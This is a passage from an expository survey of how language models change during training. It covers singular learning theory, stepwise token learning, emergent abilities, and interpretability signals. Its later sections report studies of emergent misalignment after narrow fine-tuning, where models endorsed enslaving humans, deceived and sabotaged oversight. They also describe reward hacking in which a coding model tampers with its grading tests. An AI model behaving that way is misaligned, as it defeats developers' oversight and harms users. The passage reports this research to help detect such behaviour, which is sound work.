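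In grokking, λ can be used to compare the memorised solution with the general one. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Each network had 1,024 hidden units and about 163,000 weights. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. On average, λ then rose to a peak and fell as the networks began to answer new questions correctly, even though λ was estimated from training examples alone. Curvature also peaked, but after the networks had generalised, it rose again while λ continued to fall.

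Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in λ as a move from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one. Their formulas for λ in such networks do not predict the fall they observed in experiments. For a network of this size, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for the memorised solution and about 81,000 for the general one, which would mean a rise. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula for memorisation treats the first layer as frozen, and a general solution that uses fewer of the hidden units would have a lower value. The peak came before the jump in accuracy and might serve as a warning, but the researchers did not test it as a forecast or count false alarms, as Howe did for other signals.

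### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The most common objection to the theory is that it describes a Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Kosoy regarded the link between the two as missing from the 2023 programme. Researchers within the programme acknowledge the gap, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best-understood way to train singular models. The gap matters for grokking because, in the theory, a learner switches solutions when the number of examples grows, but a network that groks sees the same examples throughout. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory to work out which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and separately follow estimates of λ during training to study when gradient descent moves from one solution to the other.

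Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects this objection despite being sceptical of the theory in other ways. Skalse previously studied why networks generalise, and argues from that research that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise even when a general solution is available. Another replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise some of the time, so the test is whether both do so equally often.

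The stage-finding method can still be used without a full answer. λ describes the landscape around a checkpoint regardless of how the weights got there, so a change in λ is informative even if no Bayesian switch caused it. The claim that plateaus mark the theory's transitions does depend on the answer, and the direct evidence for it comes mainly from toy models, such as the one with polygon-shaped solutions that Chen and colleagues studied.

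The theory's results also hold in the limit of unlimited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that with finite data the approximation can be very wrong for models with many weights. The limit can mislead even when there is only one weight. If the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*², the exact λ is 1/2, because the second term dominates near zero. But it dominates only when the size of *w* is below 0.01, where the loss is at most about 0.00000002. At larger scales the loss behaves like *w*⁴, so an estimate would come out near 1/4. That estimate is arguably more useful in practice, but it is not the λ in the theorems.

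### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's main criticism concerns generalisation. A network with 500,000 weights can fit 50,000 images in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new images, yet training usually finds one that works. Supporters had suggested that the theory explains this, because regions with low λ contain most of the probability and low λ means a simple function. Skalse replied that low λ does not necessarily mean a simple function.

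Whether λ tracks simplicity depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and the theory's general theorems leave that open. To show this, Skalse described a 15-parameter machine that learns polynomials. The coefficient of *x*⁴ is a product of five parameters, so many settings give the same curve. Skalse argued that *x*⁴ would therefore have a lower λ than simpler curves through the same data, and that the machine would be more likely to learn it.

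Murfet was not sure the example worked as described, but he accepted that one could build such a machine. In his view, λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, not how simple the resulting function looks to us. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data, and said it was fair to criticise how supporters had presented it. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, considered the polynomial machine a pathological case and expected λ to correlate with simplicity in real networks. Skalse expected that too, but said the correlation would be an extra assumption.

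*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggests that Skalse's own explanation, that most weight settings of a neural network give simple functions, could count as research on singular models. By the end of the exchange, little technical disagreement remained. Murfet thought the theory was currently useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse thought it might well help there.

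The criticism therefore has little effect on stage-finding, but it weakens the argument that a simple shortcut may beat an aligned solution, because a network that follows complicated human values need not have a high λ. Whether it does depends on the architecture, and researchers would have to measure it.

### How reliable the estimates are

The definition of λ assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't. The sampling can then drift to weights with lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, a badly chosen step size let the samples move from one kind of solution to another with lower loss, so the researchers chose step sizes by hand.

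Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint. They admit it is surprising that the method works at points so far from a minimum, and that nobody has a theoretical explanation. They speculate that it may be measuring the λ of some landscape other than the loss. Lau and colleagues' accuracy tests offer some reassurance because they included weights found by ordinary training, but only from the end of training.

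Results also depend on the sampling settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports five experiments whose step sizes differed by a factor of up to 300, because each needed its own tuning to be stable. Settings that work on a finished model can fail on an earlier checkpoint. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge, and that tuning it without a known answer can take a lot of computation. Its exact alternative handles only two parameters. Wang and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the values in transformers, but have reason to believe that comparisons between two heads rank them correctly. Most findings about stages and heads need only this ranking and the shape of the curve.

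For the 3-million-weight language model, Hoogland and colleagues took 4,000 sampling steps at every checkpoint, while training took 50,000 steps in total. The whole curve took about 200 hours on one high-end processor. They later reduced this to about two hours per run, on different hardware, by sampling less. They expect the number of samples to stay roughly constant as models grow, so each estimate would take as much compute as a fixed number of training steps. A developer could probably run estimates at selected checkpoints of a large model, but finding plateaus requires many checkpoints close together.

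### Matches found afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues marked the boundaries by a rule and then looked for changes. They already had a good idea of what to look for in the language model, because they had chosen the architecture in which Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads. A search with many measures across long stages is also likely to find something, and the second language stage lasts 5,600 steps, long enough for a small model to learn a great deal. They found nothing in the last stage of either model, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that their search did not turn up a match everywhere. Repeating the search with boundaries placed at random would be a better check.

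The boundaries also depend on choices the researchers make, including how far apart the checkpoints are, how much to smooth the curve, whether to measure time on a logarithmic scale, and how flat a plateau has to be. Once they have made these choices, the procedure needs no further judgement, so another team could fix them before training begins and record what it expects to find.

The method is also hard to use as an alarm during training, because the smooth curve is fitted to the whole run, including checkpoints saved after each boundary. A brief pause in λ is hard to tell from a lasting one until λ moves again. A team following a live run would often recognise the end of a stage only once the next had begun.

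## Is learning made of sudden steps? Evidence from larger language models

Tracking a model's sudden changes is useful only if they cover what matters and are few enough for researchers to follow. Hoogland and colleagues noted in 2023 that either condition could fail. They later found a handful of stages in two very small models, but we can't tell from those which failure is more likely in large models.

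At first sight, large models seem to change too rarely. Apart from an early bump like the one that accompanied induction heads, their average loss falls smoothly, usually along a curve close to a power law:

*L*(*t*) = *k* · *t*^−α + *E*.

Here *t* is training time, *k* and α are constants, and *E* is the loss that further training cannot remove. Similar curves describe how loss falls as developers use more data or larger models. If models learn in steps, the steps must disappear from the average.

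### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for steps in the loss on single tokens. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed set of test texts at many checkpoints, and fitted each token's curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

loss(*t*) ≈ *b* + Δ × [1 − σ(*s*(*t* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*).

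The loss starts near *b* + Δ and ends near *b*. The token's learning time, τ, is the training step at which the loss is halfway down, and *s* is the sharpness of the drop. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/*s* training steps.

Suppose a text has four tokens, with learning times of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. Each token's loss falls from 4 to 1 with a sharpness of 0.01, so most of the drop takes about 440 steps.

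| Training step | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1,500 | 1.02 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 6,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| 12,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four tokens, the average falls in steps of 0.75. With a million tokens, each step would be only 0.000003, and the average would look like a smooth curve. The curve also flattens over time because the gaps between learning times grow. Its overall shape therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage.

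### Evidence from over 110 training runs

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues first compared three runs with different random seeds. A given token's loss tended to drop at about the same time in each, so the timing was not just noise. The curves for single tokens did not follow power laws, so the power law in the average most likely came from differences in when tokens were learned.

They then shifted the curves so that all the drops lined up, and found that drops from early and late in training had nearly the same average shape. This allowed them to discard the details of each token's drop and keep only its timing. If *p*(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and *g* is the average drop's rate of fall, the total loss should fall at a rate of approximately

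Σ *p*(τ) × *g*(*t* − τ),

summed over all learning times. This closely matched the measured slope of the total loss. It also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model.

| What varied | Main runs | Model size (weights) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1 | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1–35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

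Only the first row follows one model through training. In the other two rows, the "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which a token becomes predictable, so it describes differences between separately trained models. The 6-billion-weight models were also trained on only 10 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers use for a model of that size today.

The match with the total loss is weaker evidence for sudden learning than it may seem. A sigmoid can fit a slow decline as well as a steep one, so the formula would still work if every drop were wide. The evidence for suddenness comes from how steep the fitted sigmoids are and from the raw curves, which are noisy. The published examples show clear drops at many stages of training, but the researchers selected them for their strong signal. They have released the curves for a million tokens, so others can check how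 typical the examples are.

The order in which the model learned tokens is informative whether or not the drops were sudden. On average, it learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, and then code and explicit reasoning. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required a long context.

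Wang and colleagues also used this information to change the training data. They trained a 290-million-weight model, estimated when it learned each of a billion candidate tokens, and ranked pieces of text by how many of their tokens it learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked text and less of the low-ranked. The loss on the test texts fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

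In a follow-up experiment, they adjusted the mixture throughout a run and gained about 12%. They predicted how much the model still had to learn from each text by fitting power laws, which are smooth curves, so the gain depends on knowing when a text is useful and does not require learning to be sudden. Both experiments measured how quickly the overall loss fell, so neither shows that developers could use learning times to prevent a model from gaining a particular ability.

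### Units of skill

In an earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) go further and suggest that the knowledge itself comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first.

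Suppose the *k*th most useful quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1). After the model has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining avoidable loss is the sum of the contributions from the rarer ones, which is proportional to *n*^−α. If the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its size, the loss also follows a power law in model size.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed that sudden steps can add up to a smooth trend, using an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the total loss followed a smooth power law.

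The results for language were less tidy. The researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They call the first kind monogenic, like a trait controlled by a single gene, and the second polygenic. A polygenic token might depend on several quanta that each improve the prediction a little.

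This fits awkwardly with describing each token by a single sigmoid, which can represent only one drop. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main learning event from a noisy curve, and suggest that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned the last of the patterns that token requires. If each pattern helps separately, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, a single learning time leaves out part of how the model learned to predict the token.

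We would also expect smooth improvement on a token if there were no quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

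### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

If a token depends on several skills, dividing the loss by token isn't enough to separate them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also divided it by the direction in which the weights moved. Between two nearby checkpoints, the part of an example's change in loss that is due to movement along a direction *d* is approximately

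(slope of the example's loss along *d*) × (distance the weights moved along *d*),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives a separate curve for each example in each direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss landscape curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, and kept those along which the average loss fell over the run. They then grouped examples with similar curves.

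The researchers first tried this on a 9-million-weight transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned different digits at different times. These groups did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column, as at most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. When the researchers used the separate directions, 97% of the examples in one group did.

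They also trained a 40-million-weight model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" followed the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases, such as items in a list.

Developers looking for an unexpected ability would need a method like this one, which does not require researchers to name a skill in advance. But the evidence that these changes were breakthroughs is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the sharpest bend in a curve, using the formula Chen and colleagues used for grammar, and count it as hidden if it comes after the total loss has flattened. By this measure, 36% of the groups in the addition task had hidden breakthroughs,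 compared with none when they used ordinary loss curves. However, every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so the count shows that some groups changed late but does not establish that they changed suddenly, although some of the plotted curves do look abrupt.

The method also requires frequent measurements during training. In the addition task, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, and they acknowledge that saving checkpoints this often may be infeasible for large models.

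### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

The best-known claims about sudden change concern much larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size scored much better. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero below 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models scored near zero below 68 billion. The paper compared separately trained models, so its results do not show how suddenly any one model learned.

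*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − *p*).

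| Probability of getting a digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the first row to the third, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of correct answers rises from almost nothing to more than half. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring the exact answer and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest.

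They did not conclude that sudden abilities are impossible, and later researchers have found some that still appear sudden under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold, and so did the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is good evidence that improvement has a starting point, but weaker evidence that it is abrupt. The loss falls slowly late in training, so a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss may take a long time.

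*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random seeds. The researchers scored each model by its highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no threshold. The scores still fell into separate clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the clustering. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small language models, including the length of the words the models produced.

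The loss on a token is also continuous, so the objection does not apply to sharp drops in token loss. Those drops do not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues either. Their argument begins with a smooth average loss, and an average can be smooth even if the losses on individual tokens are not.

Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a model's ability to write working programs can jump even if its accuracy on each line improves gradually. Developers can get advance notice of such a jump by measuring the gradual improvement with a finer behavioural test, without looking inside the model. Internal measures are more likely to be useful for jumps that still appear under continuous scoring.

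### Agreement between runs

A description of one model's development is of limited use if another run would have gone differently. To measure how much runs differ, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models for *PolyPythias*. With the five originals, they had ten runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints.

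The broad phases were very consistent. At about step 1,000, close to when induction heads form, the models began to do better than chance on some tasks, and researchers could first read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from their internal states. Most of this information was in place by about step 10,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models learned gender agreement and, at the same time, suddenly shifted towards words for men.

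Individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, agreement between fully trained models with different seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Forecasts of when models will learn some kind of information may therefore hold across runs even if forecasts of how a model will answer a particular question do not.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, using only measurements of the weights. At most model sizes, the runs changed state at nearly the same training steps. Some of this agreement may come from the learning-rate schedule, which all the runs shared. The method was most informative for two runs of the largest model that ended with unusually poor scores. Long before their test scores fell, these runs entered one of the states early and did not make the usual transition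 to the next.

Van der Wal and colleagues found this apparent early warning in hindsight. To predict final performance reliably from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The successful predictions covered only ten runs and mostly separated the two failed runs from the rest.

### Following features between checkpoints

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to track what a model represents as it trains. Loss curves and test scores measure what the model can do, and weight statistics reveal little about its representations. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions in the model's internal activity, called features, chosen so that adding up a few of them approximately reproduces the activity on any given input. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

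Dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint would be hard to compare. Biderman and colleagues point out that even two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features if they start from different random values. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on two or three checkpoints at once. Some features are shared between checkpoints, while others belong to only one.

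In Pythia checkpoints saved between 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens, the researchers found early features that responded to particular word pieces, such as the "ans" in "vans". Later features responded to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The features kept changing in this way after accuracy levelled off, so a flat test score does not mean a model's internal structure has settled.

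Two or three checkpoints are enough to show that a feature appeared, but not whether it appeared suddenly. Checkpoints that are far apart are also harder to describe with one dictionary. When the researchers replaced a model's activity with the crosscoder's approximation, the model's loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 for the most widely separated checkpoints. The comparison therefore missed some of what the model had learned.

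### From steps to mechanisms

A step in the loss on one token is not enough to show that the model has formed a new mechanism. When induction heads form, predictions improve on very many repeated words at about the same time, so a single mechanism can produce many steps. Other steps may mean only that the model has memorised a name. The work on induction heads also showed that a step can come from several components that each change gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether an apparent jump survives a change of metric, data or prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. The token curves meet the requirement for a continuous metric but don't show whether a mechanism is behind a step.

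Researchers can group the steps to make them more manageable. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well, and grouped the tokens whose losses would push the weights in similar directions. Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But the researchers say that the groups only give examples of skills without explaining how the model performs them, and that the method takes too much compute to use on large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues also identified skills by what the examples in a group had in common, without tracing them to circuits.

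Models may also learn an overwhelming number of skills. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. If their theory is right, halving the avoidable loss would take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many skills. Most of the additional skills would be rare, and each would have almost no effect on the total loss. Sudden changes would then matter, but there would be far too many to study one by one, which is the failure Hoogland and colleagues called "too frequent".

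A developer worried about one dangerous ability could instead choose texts that require it and track the loss on those texts alone, so that averaging over other texts would not hide a step. Automatic grouping might find abilities that nobody had thought to test for, but a person would still have to recognise which of thousands of groups were dangerous.

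## Unwanted traits that appear during fine-tuning

Dangerous changes are easier to look for in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Fine-tuning is short, starts from a finished model, and usually uses data chosen for one purpose. Developers can therefore compare the model before and after to see what else changed. Sometimes the model has acquired a trait that nobody meant to teach it, which is close to what developmental researchers hope to catch.

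### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues report the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and gave harmful or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

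Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent the examples imply. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

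### When the change happens

To see when the misalignment appeared, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba several times and tested it every 10 steps. They examined its answers and the probability it gave to misaligned choices, which can rise before any answer changes. Runs on secure and insecure code looked similar until about step 40. After that, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising steadily in the insecure runs and levelled off or fell in the secure ones. The two groups had already diverged on the coding task by then, but because coding performance went on improving after step 40, the researchers concluded that stopping early would not be a simple remedy.

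*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, and saved a checkpoint about every five steps in runs of roughly 40. At each checkpoint, a judge model scored the fine-tuned model's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, were misaligned in both of their runs.

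The sharpest change was in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In one run, its gap from the secure copy stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding skill, and then widened quickly. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill on average, but only 75% in one run.

"Safe" here means that the gap was not yet statistically significant, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose these checkpoints after seeing the whole run. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for one model it was 24 in one run and 12 in the other, so a developer could not set a stopping point in advance and would have to keep testing. The two teams agree that the narrow skill starts to form first but disagree about whether the interval is long enough to use. That probably depends on the model and on how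 much of the skill a developer is willing to give up.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason for caution, since misalignment increased as training loss fell in most of its runs. The researchers tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, but none produced a model that learned the data equally well and was clearly less misaligned.

### Finding the direction of a trait

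None of these measurements of timing required looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues did look inside, using a sparse dictionary of 2.1 million features, in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
2. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it answers.
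3. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and to prompts that try to get around safety training by asking the model to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models the researchers had trained from the aligned ones.

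One possible explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice causes broader misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so strengthening one of them is an easy way to lower the loss during fine-tuning, and the character's other habits come with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features linked to such characters in four open models. Steering with a single feature caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't establish when in pretraining the features formed.

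A persona vector is a direction that researchers extract from nothing more than a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), a tendency to make things up, or malice. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers the same questions under both, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

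*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

They can then measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along this direction:

movement = (average activity after − average activity before) · *v* / |*v*|.

Suppose the activity were only two numbers and *v* were (3, 4), which has length 5. A shift of (0.6, 0.8) gives a movement of (1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 1. A shift of (0.8, −0.6) is just as large but gives 0, because the model has changed in a way unrelated to the trait. Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching vector.

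The same calculation can screen data before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can measure how far the activity on a training example differs from the base model's along the persona vector, and flag examples with a large difference. This catches some examples that content filters miss. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows how much those filters can miss. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

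*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard extraction method gave no usable direction, although the researchers could take one from a related fine-tuned model.

### Keeping a trait from forming

Barez and colleagues report that developers can also limit how much of a trait a model acquires by adding the trait's persona vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards, which is called "preventative steering". Because the vector already supplies the trait, there is less pressure to change the weights to produce it. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, apparently because training compensated for the subtraction. Drake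 and Eberstadt ran each condition only once.

Nadaf tried removing the persona directions altogether. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from it. He then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When he added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

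When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. The directions seem to matter more for forming the trait than for expressing it, which is good evidence that the timing of an intervention can matter. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning its training task, as its adherence to the bad advice fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that this removal may have eliminated the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. A developer who wants to keep a useful skill and lose only the side effect would need a more selective method.

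Misalignment of this kind can also be easy to repair afterwards, so developers who miss the warning during training may still be able to fix it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced misalignment nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than fine-tuning on secure code did.

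### Does the inside change first?

Wang and colleagues have the most striking evidence that an internal signal can reveal misalignment that a behavioural test misses. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Because they compared finished models trained on different mixtures, the results show that the feature was more sensitive than the test, but not that it would have risen earlier within a single training run.

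In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although the feature had become more active. Broader tests then found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature, which was found by studying one kind of bad behaviour, was therefore also more active in a model with other kinds.

Nadaf used the direction of the first training step to forecast how far the model's answer to each test question would shift towards misalignment over 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Much of this correlation reflected how easily each answer shifted under any fine-tuning, including on harmless educational code. The first step on insecure code pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but insecure code did not lead to more of them by the end of training, when 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with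 4.5–8.0% for educational code.

Zhang and colleagues looked even earlier, at the model's activity on each test question before fine-tuning. They measured this activity along 150 random directions and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how aligned each answer would be after fine-tuning. It explained 20–50% of the variation between questions, which suggests that a model's existing representations influence where misalignment will appear. But fitting this statistical model required scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not use it to decide whether a new dataset was safe.

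A change in behaviour can also give early warning of malicious answers. In *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model every two steps during fine-tuning. When trained on bad medical data, the model began making things up almost at once and gave malicious answers later. They report a gap of 18 to 22 checkpoints between the two, although their onset times suggest six or seven. When trained on bad mathematical data, the model also made things up, but malicious answers stayed close to zero, so treating made-up answers as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

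Few researchers have tracked internal measures and behaviour together through fine-tuning, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists doing so as a next step. Narrow fine-tuning may also make internal signals look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used several methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Even when models were matched for how strongly they showed a quirk, interpretability tools were much better at finding it in some than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the quirk training into a model's ordinary post-training data, which is more realistic.

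### Predicting reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can produce another unwanted trait, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests used to grade its program.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with tests that it could cheat in three known ways. At successive checkpoints, they asked the model about a fixed set of solutions and recorded its internal activity before it replied. Three abilities appeared one after another, all before the model began cheating regularly.

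| What developed | Step at which it appeared in activity | Step at which it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 96 | 103 |
| Regular cheating | – | 164 |

A score that required all three abilities crossed the researchers' threshold about 40 steps before regular cheating began. It also predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did alone. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but had a high score were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Removing the relevant directions from the model's activity reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, with little loss of coding accuracy.

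The internal signal changed only four to seven steps before the model's answers did. Beigi and colleagues derived its directions from step 200, after the cheating had begun, so nobody could have used them at step 22 of the same run. Asking the model questions does not require a later checkpoint, so most of the usable warning came from a behavioural test.

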